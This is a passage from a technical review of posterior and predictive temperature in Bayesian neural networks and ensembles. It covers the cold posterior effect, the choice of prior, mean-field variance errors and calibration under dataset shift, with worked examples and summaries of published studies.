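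Izmailov and colleagues found that exact sampling was, surprisingly, the least robust of the methods they compared on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. At high levels of corruption, a single ordinary network did better. Cooling the posterior considerably improved the results on noisy images, so T = 1 can be best for ordinary test data but too warm for shifted data.

### Priors that resemble trained networks

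Fortuin, Ober, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) followed up the suspicion about the prior in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. Nobody has clear beliefs about individual weights, so they looked at the weights that ordinary training produces without a prior, and built priors with the same general shape as the distribution of those weights.

In fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, they found that the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with most close to zero and a few very large. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, neighbouring weights in a filter tended to have similar values. These correlations appeared in every layer of ResNet-20 and were stronger in the later layers.

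They compared four priors:

- The *isotropic Gaussian*, the usual choice, gives every weight the same independent Gaussian distribution.
- The *Laplace* distribution has heavier tails. At five standard deviations from zero, the log-density of a Gaussian has fallen by 12.5 from its peak, while that of a Laplace distribution has fallen by only 7.1, so large weights cost less.
- The *Student-t* distribution also has heavy tails. They used three degrees of freedom, which makes the tails very heavy but keeps the variance finite.
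- The *correlated Gaussian*, for convolutional networks only, makes the correlation between two weights in a filter fall exponentially with their distance. Adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners of a 3×3 filter have one of 0.06.

They sampled with a method close to that of Wenzel and colleagues. Each run made 2,700 passes through the training data and kept 250 networks. They did five runs for every combination of prior, temperature, architecture and dataset. The main experiments took about 10,000 hours on graphics processors. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

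| Network and data | Best priors on error and NLL | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, on MNIST and FashionMNIST | Laplace and Student-t | Present with the Gaussian, gone or reversed with heavy tails |
| Convolutional, on MNIST and FashionMNIST | Gaussian and correlated Gaussian | Present with both, absent with heavy tails |
| ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Correlated Gaussian | Stronger with the correlated Gaussian than with the plain one |

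For fully connected networks, the results support the idea that a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect. A prior that matched the trained weights predicted better at T = 1, and cooling no longer helped. Temperatures above 1 made predictions worse with every prior, so the best temperature for heavy-tailed priors was close to 1.

The correlated prior also performed better in ResNets, but its advantage was small near T = 1 and larger at low temperatures, so it strengthened the cold posterior effect. Heavy-tailed priors weakened the effect in convolutional networks, but mostly because they did worse at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues concluded that a bad prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, but that the cause in large image classifiers remained unclear. Like Izmailov and colleagues, they found that the effect nearly vanished in ResNets trained without data augmentation.

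The ResNet evidence is also a little weaker because the sampling was harder. Fortuin and colleagues checked convergence with R-hat, which compares the variation between runs with the variation within each run and should be very close to 1. Measured on the loss, it stayed below 1.01 for the smaller networks but reached 1.07 for ResNets with augmentation and 1.12 without it. On small regression problems, T = 1 was best for every dataset, but R-hat was between 1.5 and 2.5, so those runs had not converged.

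The calibration results differ from the accuracy results. For MNIST, Fortuin and colleagues measured calibration on rotated digits, so the MNIST score also reflects behaviour on shifted inputs. Cooling improved calibration on FashionMNIST and worsened it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors lowered the error on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, but they improved calibration only on FashionMNIST and worsened it on MNIST.

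Their CIFAR-10 finding conflicts with that of Wenzel and colleagues, who reported that cooling improved the ECE and the Brier score as well as accuracy. Fortuin and colleagues overlook that result when they say the earlier paper considered only error and likelihood. The choice of test images may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a posterior temperature chosen for accuracy or NLL does not reliably give calibrated probabilities.

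In an appendix, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with mean-field variational inference. It did far worse than sampling on every measure except calibration, and particularly badly without cooling. The four priors performed about equally.

### Why mean-field inference benefits from cooling

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), with Fortuin as senior author, give a reason why mean-field inference may need cooling even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right, in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They studied linear regression with Gaussian noise, where the exact posterior is a Gaussian with a known formula, so one can compute the error of the mean-field approximation directly.

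Mean-field inference understates uncertainty in the weights, but its effect on uncertainty in the predictions can be different. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, so every training point lies on the line x₁ = x₂. The data then determine the sum of the two weights fairly well but give no information about their difference. Let the exact posterior variance be 0.1 in the direction along the data and 1, the same as the prior variance, in the direction across it.

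Mean-field inference cannot represent this shape because it treats the weights as independent. Its best approximation gives each weight a variance of 1 divided by that weight's average precision, where precision is the reciprocal of variance. The precision is 10 along the data and 1 across it. Each weight's axis lies at 45 degrees to both directions, so its average precision is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 and its variance is 1/5.5 = 0.182. Because the weights have equal variances and no correlation, the variance is 0.182 in every direction.

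The mean-field variance of 0.182 is too large along the data, where the exact variance is 0.1, and much too small in the untested direction, where it is 1. A posterior temperature T multiplies the mean-field variance by T, so the right T is 0.1/0.182 = 0.55 for inputs that resemble the training data and 1/0.182 = 5.5 for inputs in the untested direction.

The error along the data grows with the number of weights. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs, again all equal to one another in the training data, and the exact variances are the same as before. The precision is 10 in one direction and 1 in the other 1,023. The average precision is 1,033/1,024 = 1.009, so mean-field inference gives a variance of 0.991 in every direction.

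| Number of weights | Direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | T that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Across the data | 1 | 0.182 | 5.5 |
| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | Across the data | 1 | 0.991 | 1.01 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximation's variance is almost back to the prior variance, as if there were no data. The variance is wrong, but the mean is still correct because mean-field inference finds the exact posterior mean in linear regression.

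Odgers and colleagues prove that the problem is general for linear regression with a prior that gives every weight the same variance. Let σ² be the noise variance, N the number of training examples, P the number of weights, α the prior precision and V the sum of the posterior variances of all the weights. The predictive variance that comes from uncertainty about the weights, averaged over the training inputs, is

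(σ²/N) · (P − α·V)

The formula holds for both the exact posterior and the mean-field approximation. Mean-field inference never makes V too large and usually makes it too small, so it subtracts too little and overstates the variance at the training inputs. Understating the uncertainty about the weights therefore leads it to overstate the uncertainty about the predictions. In the two-weight example, V is 1.1 for the exact posterior and 0.364 for the approximation, so the brackets are 0.9 and 1.636. The second bracket is 1.82 times the first, the same as the ratio of 0.182 to 0.1.

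In this setting the posterior is Gaussian, so cooling it by raising it to the power 1/T leaves its mean unchanged and multiplies all its variances by T. The mean-field approximation changes in the same way, so one can fit the model once and adjust T afterwards. A neural network's posterior is not Gaussian, so shrinking the fitted variances only approximates a new fit at a lower temperature. Ryum and Kang did something similar when they halved the standard deviations of their mean-field networks, which divides the variances by four.

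The posterior temperature T leaves the noise variance σ² in the prediction unchanged, whereas the factor s for regression multiplies the whole predicted standard deviation. In the two-weight example with a noise variance of 1, an input of length 1 along the data has an exact predicted variance of 1.1 and a mean-field variance of 1.182. Either T = 0.55 or s² = 0.931 corrects this. For an input twice as far out, the weights contribute four times as much variance, so the exact value is 1.4 and the mean-field value is 1.727. T = 0.55 still gives 1.4, but s² = 0.931 gives 1.61. The posterior temperature works better here because the error is only in the variance from the weights. It could not correct a wrong noise estimate.

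Odgers and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 2 and 1,024 inputs, averaging each over 10,000 repetitions. For test points similar to the training data, NLL was best at a T below 1, and the best T was much lower with 1,024 inputs. Cooling too much did less harm than cooling too little, because a T near zero concentrates the posterior on a single good set of weights, while T = 1 can leave it close to the prior. For test points at right angles to the data, the best T was above 1 with 2 inputs and close to 1 with 1,024.

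They then used real regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables. To let a linear model fit curves, they replaced the inputs with 500 bell-shaped functions of them. They held out a test set similar to the training data and a dissimilar one, made by sorting the examples by one feature and cutting off an end. For each of 15 random splits, they tried 100 temperatures to find the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact Bayesian ones, by five measures of distance.

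On the training data and the similar test set, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and every measure. On the dissimilar test set it was always higher, and often above 1. No single posterior temperature suited both test sets, which matches the two-weight example.

The researchers chose these temperatures to make the mean-field model agree with the exact Bayesian model, not by comparing predictions with outcomes, so a mean-field model at its best T inherits whatever miscalibration the exact model has. The evidence on neural networks is also limited. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks on points from a sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty bands than the one with 16, although both fitted the data reasonably well. Their theory would predict this, but it is a single example.

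### Temperature and inference method against prior

The 2021 study used expensive sampling, while most people who use Bayesian neural networks rely on cheaper approximations. In November 2026, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether the choice of prior still matters with those approximations. They compared seven methods:

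- Two versions of mean-field variational inference were Bayes by Backprop, the standard one, and IVON, a newer one that trains much like a common optimiser.
- One Laplace approximation used a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights.
- Four particle methods trained a set of networks together, as in a deep ensemble, with a force that pushes them apart. In two of them the force acted on the weights, and in the other two it acted on the networks' outputs.

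They combined each method with four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy, which has even heavier tails) and with temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. They ran every combination with three random seeds on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation.

The prior mattered much less than the method and the temperature. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors nearly coincided at all temperatures. Both mean-field methods improved a good deal with cooling, but even at their best temperatures they were the weakest on all three datasets. The Laplace approximation was also sensitive to temperature, and it had a good NLL but a poor ECE. The particle methods were the strongest overall and often matched or beat an ordinary network. Cooling had little effect on them when the force acted on the weights and slightly more when it acted on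 the outputs.

The particle methods' weak response to temperature makes sense given how they work. Cooling multiplies the pull towards probable weights by 1/T but leaves the repulsion between networks unchanged. At a very low T the repulsion has little effect, and the result is close to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members still differ because they started from different random weights. Cooling a mean-field posterior, by contrast, removes nearly all the variation between the networks sampled from it.

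This result does not necessarily contradict the 2021 study, in which heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks. Cheng and colleagues tested no fully connected networks, and the 2021 appendix had already shown that mean-field inference was insensitive to the prior, probably because a crude approximation of the posterior hides the differences between priors. Cheng and colleagues also kept the settings of each prior fixed and tested no correlated priors, which had been the best choice for ResNets.

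The temperature results have other limits. For each combination, Cheng and colleagues chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may favour settings with good accuracy but poor probabilities. They attribute spikes in the NLL and ECE of the Laplace approximation to this choice. They tried no temperature above 1, so they could not have found a case where a warm posterior is best. They also compared NLL and ECE without first fitting a predictive temperature to each method, which Ashukha and colleagues found necessary for a fair comparison. This problem does not affect the differences in accuracy.

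Fortuin and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the posterior temperature on validation data, and only then put effort into choosing among simple priors.

### Choosing a posterior temperature

Tuning on validation data requires choosing what to tune for, and Pitas and Arbel argue that accuracy and calibration conflict. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets, placed a Laplace approximation around each network, and averaged the predictions of 100 sampled networks at a range of temperatures. They tempered the posterior by raising only the likelihood to a power.

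As the posterior cooled, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. The coldest posterior, which is practically the original network, was almost always the most accurate. The best temperature for NLL was below 1, equal to 1 or above 1, depending on the dataset. Some randomness in the weights reduced the ECE, but only on FashionMNIST did Pitas and Arbel find a temperature that improved the ECE and kept the accuracy of the original network.

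This is a serious objection to using the posterior temperature as a calibration tool, at least with this method, because a predictive temperature applied to the original network reduces its ECE without reducing its accuracy. But the objection doesn't apply to every Bayesian method. Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging over the exact posterior improved accuracy, and Wenzel and colleagues found the same for a cold posterior. The Laplace approximation is a weak case, since Ashukha and colleagues had found that averaging its samples gains almost nothing.

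Pitas and Arbel also doubt that a temperature only corrects a wrong likelihood or prior. The posterior favours weights that are probable given the training data, but no theorem guarantees that averaging over it gives the best predictions on new data. They find the need to tune a temperature unsurprising because mathematical bounds on the error on new data often include one.

The usual way to tune the posterior temperature is a grid search, which samples the posterior again at every value. In a 2025 conference paper, Ng and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. They fit the weights of a single network and a predictive temperature T together on the training data, stopping when the likelihood on a validation set no longer improves. They then discard the weights and use T as the posterior temperature for sampling. They reason that T measures how noisy the labels are, which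 the posterior must also account for.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, estimating the temperature T took 35 minutes and sampling at that T took another 327. A grid search over ten temperatures would have taken 3,270 minutes, about nine times as long. Both approaches reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 89.9% without augmentation and 92.8% with it. On one of three regression datasets, however, T = 1 had a slightly lower error than the estimated temperature.

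The theory behind the method covers only linear regression, and Ng and colleagues warn that a poorly tuned optimiser can give a poor temperature. One reason may be that, in a classifier with a linear last layer, halving both T and that layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The likelihood alone then cannot determine T, so the value found depends partly on the starting weights and the course of training.

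Statisticians who work on "generalised Bayes", a framework in which the likelihood can be raised to a power, often recommend warm temperatures. Ng and colleagues attribute the contradiction to different aims. Those statisticians mostly want reliable intervals for the parameters of a small model that may be wrong, while deep-learning researchers want good predictions from a very large one.

Ng and colleagues also tested using the estimated T twice, first for sampling and then on each member's probabilities before averaging them. This generally gave a better likelihood than the ordinary average on the regression datasets and on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10, where some scores were so poor that they fell outside the plotted range.

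The posterior and predictive temperatures need separate values. A posterior temperature of 0.01 can be reasonable for an image classifier, since it only narrows the set of networks. A predictive temperature of 0.01 raises a member's odds to the hundredth power, so an answer with odds of 55 to 45 goes from a probability of 55% to almost 100%.

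## What happens when the data change

Most of the experiments so far fitted and tested the temperature on data from the same source. In use, a model often receives data from a different source, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife project moves its cameras to another forest. In most of the shifts discussed here, the possible answers and their meanings stay the same while the inputs change, and sometimes the frequency of each answer changes too.

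### Why a fitted temperature stops fitting

Temperature scaling fits a temperature that matches confidence to accuracy on held-out examples, then keeps it fixed. When the data change, the model's raw confidence usually falls much less than its accuracy, so the fixed temperature leaves the predictions overconfident.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested temperature scaling on satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and added synthetic cloud to the test images at five levels of severity. At the third level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model was over-confident. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE was 40.0% without temperature scaling and 40.3% with a temperature fitted on 400 clear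 images. These models had an ECE of only about 3% on clear images, so their fitted temperatures were probably close to 1.

The same experiments suggest why confidence changes so little. Corruption changed the outputs of the satellite encoders less than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, although the satellite encoders lost just as much useful information. The classifier on top therefore receives nearly the same numbers as before and stays nearly as confident. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across 15 encoders, with one clear exception. Panopticon's outputs also changed little, but it was the least over-confident of all.

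A temperature fitted to one dataset can be far off on another. Suppose a model always states 90% on yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time, so T = 2 calibrates it. On new data it still states 90% but is right only 60% of the time. The log-odds are 2.197 for 90% and 0.405 for 60%, so it now needs T = 2.197/0.405 ≈ 5.4.

| | No scaling (90%) | T = 2 (75%) | T = 5.4 (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
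| Familiar data, right 75% of the time: NLL | 0.655 | 0.562 | 0.612 |
| New data, right 60% of the time: NLL | 0.984 | 0.727 | 0.673 |
| New data: confidence minus accuracy | 30 points | 15 points | 0 |

The old temperature still halves the over-confidence on the new data. But the NLL of 0.727 is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by predicting 50% every time.

Pooled predictions can fail in another way, even if accuracy doesn't drop. The two calibrated members in the earlier example each give 80% to their answer, make independent errors, and need T = 0.5 after averaging. If fog hides one of the two cues, both members rely on the other and always make the same mistakes.

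| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 68% of questions | 100% of questions |
| Pool's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence, no scaling | 70.4% | 80% |
| Average confidence, T = 0.5 | 80% | 94.1% |
| NLL, no scaling | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| NLL, T = 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.615 |

The unscaled pool is now perfectly calibrated, and the temperature makes it 14 points over-confident. Checking the members' accuracy on the new data would not reveal the problem, because each is still right 80% of the time. But they agree at a different rate, and measuring that requires no labels.

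An over-confident model gets a temperature above 1. Shifted data usually require an even higher temperature, so the old correction is too weak but still helps. An under-confident model gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence, and after a shift this can be worse than no correction. Pooled predictions are particularly at risk of this because they are often under-confident on familiar data.

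Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that temperature scaling can improve the calibration of single networks on ordinary images but worsen it on corrupted ones. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three fairly recent image architectures, were under-confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. On images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, the networks' ECE before temperature scaling improved as the corruption got worse, because their accuracy fell closer to their confidence. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five severity levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth.

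Architecture alone does not determine how corruption changes a network's ECE. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, the networks' ECE rose with corruption, as usual. The researchers attribute the networks' different behaviour on ImageNet to pretraining on very large collections of similar photographs.

### Ensembles compared with a scaled single network

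Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared temperature scaling with ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods as the test data became less like the training data. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five intensities. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the task is to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. They fitted the temperature on clean validation data.

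The table gives the ECE at the median and 75th percentile of the corrupted versions, so the second row for each dataset describes the more difficult versions.

| Data | Single network | Single network, scaled | Ensemble of ten | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
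| ImageNet, 75th percentile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| Ad clicks, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| Ad clicks, 75th percentile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 11.6% |

On the images, scaling a single network helped at every level of corruption. At the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, the scaled network had a lower ECE than the ensemble (2.2% against 3.1%), but its ECE was higher than the ensemble's as the corruption grew. On the advertisements, scaling made the ECE, NLL and Brier score worse. One would expect this if the fitted temperature was below 1, but Ovadia and colleagues do not report its value.

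The ensemble's advantage on images did not come from having more parameters, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Most of the gain came from the first five members. The ranking was different on rotated handwritten digits, where mean-field variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. This advantage did not carry over to the larger datasets, where the method was hard to train.

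The results support ensembles over a single network with temperature scaling, but they do not settle whether to scale an ensemble, because Ovadia and colleagues scaled only the single network.

Calibration scores on familiar data are also a poor guide for choosing among models. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clear images and again on cloudy ones, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ensembles also helped less on cloudy images. For the encoder Prithvi, averaging five classifiers lowered the ECE by 2.6 points at the third level of cloud but raised it by 2.7 points at the fifth. All five classifiers used the same encoder's output, so they probably made mostly the same mistakes.

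### Signed errors under realistic shifts

Artificial corruption is convenient because researchers can vary it in steps, but real changes in the data may behave differently. Seligmann and colleagues tested Bayesian methods and ensembles on six datasets with natural shifts: animal photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years, cell images from new laboratory batches, online comments about particular social groups, product reviews by new reviewers, and satellite images used to estimate wealth in African countries. They reported the signed calibration error, which is negative when a model is over-confident and positive when it is under-confident.

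Ensembling any of the methods almost always reduced over-confidence, but it could also make the predictions under-confident. On the animal photographs, a single ordinary network was 14.0 points over-confident and an ensemble of five only 1.5. A single Laplace approximation was 5.2 points over-confident, but an ensemble of five was 4.6 points under-confident. Ensembling the Laplace approximations barely reduced the size of the error, and the single approximation and the ensemble need temperatures on opposite sides of 1.

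On the two text datasets, ensembles were almost never more accurate or better calibrated than single models. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Both tasks used the same small architecture, DistilBERT, so the result may be specific to it.

They also ran the methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the sign of the error changed with the severity of the corruption. The last row uses the very long MCMC run of Izmailov and colleagues, who had found that exact sampling performs poorly on corrupted images.

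| Signed error, in points | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −4.5 | −8.0 | −12.8 | −21.7 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.3 | −0.3 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| SWAG | +4.2 | +4.7 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | +9.9 | +11.7 | +11.7 | +8.2 |
| Long MCMC run | +6.8 | +6.4 | +1.7 | −5.4 |

Seligmann and colleagues fitted no temperatures, but the table indicates what a temperature fitted on the clean images would do. For the single network it would be above 1, but increasingly too low as the level rises. For the deep ensemble it would be close to 1 and would barely change the over-confidence at higher levels. For SWAG and the MCMC run it would be below 1, which would help on clean images but add to the over-confidence at level 5. The ensemble of SWAG models is the only method for which a temperature below 1 would still correct in the right direction at every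 level, because its predictions are so under-confident on clean images.

### Adding other images to the calibration data

If a temperature fails because the calibration data are too similar to the training data, one remedy is to fit it on less similar data. In 2021 Christian Tomani and colleagues proposed randomly distorting the held-out images before fitting. In 2022 Yaodong Yu and colleagues proposed fitting a separate temperature on each of several sources of data and learning to predict the temperature for a new source.

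Both methods need the calibration data to resemble what comes later. Suppose we fit one temperature to an equal mix of the familiar and new data in the first example above, where the model is right 75% of the time on the familiar data and 60% on the new data. The fit gives T = 3.0 and a confidence of 67.5%, which is 7.5 points too low on the familiar data and 7.5 points too high on the new data. If the real shift is milder or more severe than the distorted images, the size of the error changes. Predicting a temperature for each source avoids this compromise but requires several representative sources, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call highly impractical in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

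Labelling some of the new data is more direct. In the example, labelling 100 inputs would give an estimate of the new accuracy with a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to remove most of a 15-point gap. This works only if the user can get the labels and the data do not change again.

Roschewitz and colleagues studied a cheaper alternative that needs no examples of the shift. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts:

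| Dataset | Task | What changes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Ordinary photographs | Subgroups within each class | 17 |
| Entity30 | Ordinary photographs | Subgroups within each class | 30 |
| iWildCam | Animals in camera-trap photographs | Location, class frequencies | 182 |
| DomainNet | Objects in photographs | Photographs become sketches, paintings and clip art | 345 |
| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms | Scanner | 4 |
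| Chest X-rays | Disease or no finding | Scanner, patients, class frequencies | 2 |
| Retinal photographs | Grade of diabetic eye disease | Equipment, patients, class frequencies | 5 |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides | Staining at different hospitals | 2 |

For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch with five training losses and also fine-tuned large pretrained models. They then compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, a more flexible combination of the two, and an energy-based method that gives each input its own temperature. Only the combination could change the top answer, and it tended to lower accuracy.

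The energy-based method had an advantage over the others because its designers fit it partly on images unrelated to the task, here photographs of textures such as fabric and stone. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore gave the same images to the other methods. None of the classes is correct for a texture image, so its label assigns a probability of 1/C to each of the C classes. These labels penalise any confidence, which pushes the fitted temperature up.

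Take the model that predicts with 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time. If one texture image is added for every ten ordinary ones, and the model is also 90% confident on those, the fitted temperature rises from 2 to 2.24 and the corrected confidence falls from 75% to 72.7%. The model is then 2.3 points under-confident on familiar data. On the new data, where it is right 60% of the time, it is 12.7 points over-confident instead of 15. With more classes the corrected confidence falls further, since an even split across the classes leaves less probability for the top answer.

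For single networks, this extra softening improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets, regardless of the training loss. Plain temperature scaling with texture images was the most consistent method, and at least as good as the energy-based one. When all methods used the texture images, the differences between them were not statistically significant. The textures helped even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like them.

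Adding the texture images made calibration worse on familiar data, sometimes much worse. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on five of the eight datasets. It arises because the texture images carry no information about how far accuracy will fall, so they lower the model's confidence by an amount that depends on how many are used. About one for every ten ordinary calibration images gave a reasonable compromise for most datasets and methods. The user has to assume that the shift will make the model over-confident, and that it will be large enough to justify lowering the model's confidence.

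Other ways of making predictions more cautious have a similar drawback. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the simple classifier on top of each encoder with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution over functions. This roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

Training can also make predictions less confident. In Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of eight datasets without a later correction. With a correction, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

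### Calibrating before averaging

On familiar data, Rahaman and Thiery found that calibrating after averaging worked better than calibrating each member first. Roschewitz and colleagues found the reverse under shift. They built ensembles from random combinations of three trained classifiers and applied each correction either to the members or to the average. On the shifted test sets, temperature scaling before averaging always gave a lower ECE than scaling afterwards. On the familiar test sets, scaling afterwards was better for five of the eight datasets. The result held for both kinds of training loss they tried with ensembles.

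The example with two members shows how both findings can be true. Each member is already calibrated, so calibrating before averaging does not change the pool. That pool is under-confident when the members' errors are independent and exactly calibrated when they are identical. Calibrating after averaging, with T = 0.5, gives a pool that is calibrated when the errors are independent but over-confident when they are identical. It removes the under-confidence that would have offset the effect of the errors becoming more alike. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it also fits their finding that texture images often made ensembles worse on both familiar and shifted data, probably because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

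Whether to calibrate before or after averaging therefore depends on the data the user expects. Calibrating first makes sense if the new data will reduce the ensemble's accuracy, relative to its confidence, by about as much as averaging reduced its confidence. If the data stay familiar, calibrating first leaves the ensemble under-confident with no benefit. The comparison did not test a single temperature shared by all members and applied before averaging, which had matched scaling afterwards on familiar data.

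Whether the models were scaled before or after averaging mattered less than using an ensemble at all. With every correction method, ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, and ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models were much better than those trained from scratch. Fine-tuning pretrained models, scaling each with its own temperature and then averaging their predictions gave the best results overall.

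### A temperature for each input

A single temperature applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although they may need opposite ones, as Odgers and colleagues found for the posterior temperature in mean-field inference. In 2022 Tom Joy and colleagues proposed predicting a separate temperature for each input. Varying the temperature between inputs does not change accuracy.

Such a method needs a way to tell, without a label, that accuracy is low for an input. The methods differ mainly in the signal they use for this.

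Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the network's internal layers to measure how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and adjusts the temperature accordingly. One can add it to most other corrections. When Roschewitz and colleagues did so, it helped substantially on the mammograms, made some methods worse on the tissue slides and had little effect on three other datasets. The method assumes that inputs move away from the training data when the model gets worse at classifying them. This may not hold for models like the satellite encoders, whose outputs changed little while accuracy collapsed.

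The energy of a prediction with logits z_k is −log Σ_k exp(z_k), so logits of 3, 1 and 0 give an energy of −3.17. Adding 5 to all three lowers the energy to −8.17 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the energy carries information that the probabilities do not. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that fits one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified held-out images and another to those of misclassified and texture images. It then lowers the ordinary temperature for inputs whose energy is typical of correct answers and raises it for those whose energy is typical of wrong ones. The method assumes that errors on the new data will have energies like those of the old errors or the textures.

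The energy is not useful for a pooled prediction if only the probabilities are available. The log-probabilities then serve as logits, and because the probabilities sum to one, the energy is always −log 1 = 0. It has to be computed from each member's logits before averaging.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) sets the temperature from the margin between the top two logits, which is 2 for logits of 3, 1 and 0. The paper reports better calibration than a single temperature, or one temperature per class, on corrupted ImageNet images, on sketches and on a version of ImageNet in which some classes are rare. The method relies on the margin being related to accuracy, and on that relation holding after the shift. In the example where the model always gives 90% confidence, the margin is the same for every input before and after the shift, so the temperature would be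 the same too.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) ranks an input's confidence among all the confidences and uses two fitted parameters to turn that rank into a temperature. The stated advantage is that the ranks stay the same if a shift stretches all the logits but roughly preserves their order. This requires ranking the inputs within the new data, because a general rise in confidence would move every input up the old ranking. The method would also fail to correct for a shift that makes all inputs harder by a similar amount. Their ranks and temperatures would not change, so the model would stay over-confident.

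Disagreement between an ensemble's members is one more signal, but it disappears when a shift leads the members to make the same mistakes, as in the two-member example.

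## Reports from scientific and medical use

Researchers in several fields have fitted a temperature, or something very similar, as a step in a larger project. The four cases below show that the correction is practical outside the usual benchmark images. In two of them, the fitted value changes the width of the predictions by only about 5%. The cases are not enough to rank methods in general, because each paper uses its own data, scores and rule for choosing the temperature, and three of the four use only simulated data.

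### The direction of cosmic rays

When an extremely energetic particle from space hits the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of particles that emits a radio pulse a few nanoseconds long. An array of antennas can recover the original particle's direction from the pulse's arrival times. Macias, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Direction Reconstruction of Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic Rays...*, developed a system to do this using about 8,200 simulated showers. They modelled the antennas on a prototype array of about 300 in the Gobi Desert.

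Their system starts from a standard formula that treats the pulse as a flat wavefront, and a neural network adds a small correction. Three normalizing flows, networks that reshape a Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, then each output a distribution over directions, and the system averages the three. Researchers in this field call the result a posterior, but because it is a distribution over the unknown direction, in this report's terms it is a predictive distribution, and the temperature that Macias and colleagues applied to it is a predictive temperature. They credit the idea to the cold posteriors paper by Wenzel and colleagues, who tempered the distribution over weights instead.

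The researchers chose the temperature T by coverage instead of negative log-likelihood. For each shower, they took the smallest cone of directions that holds 68% of the predicted probability. Coverage is the share of these cones that contain the true direction, which is 68% if the predictions are calibrated. They set aside a fifth of the validation showers, about 250 by their description of the split, and searched a grid for the T that brought coverage closest to 68%.

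The best value was T = 0.90, which sharpens the predictions slightly. On held-out showers, the cones contained the true direction 71% of the time, plus or minus 2 points. If anything, the system is therefore still slightly under-confident, which Macias and colleagues consider the safer error in astronomy. With 250 showers, an estimate of coverage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the fit could not be expected to match the intended coverage much more closely.

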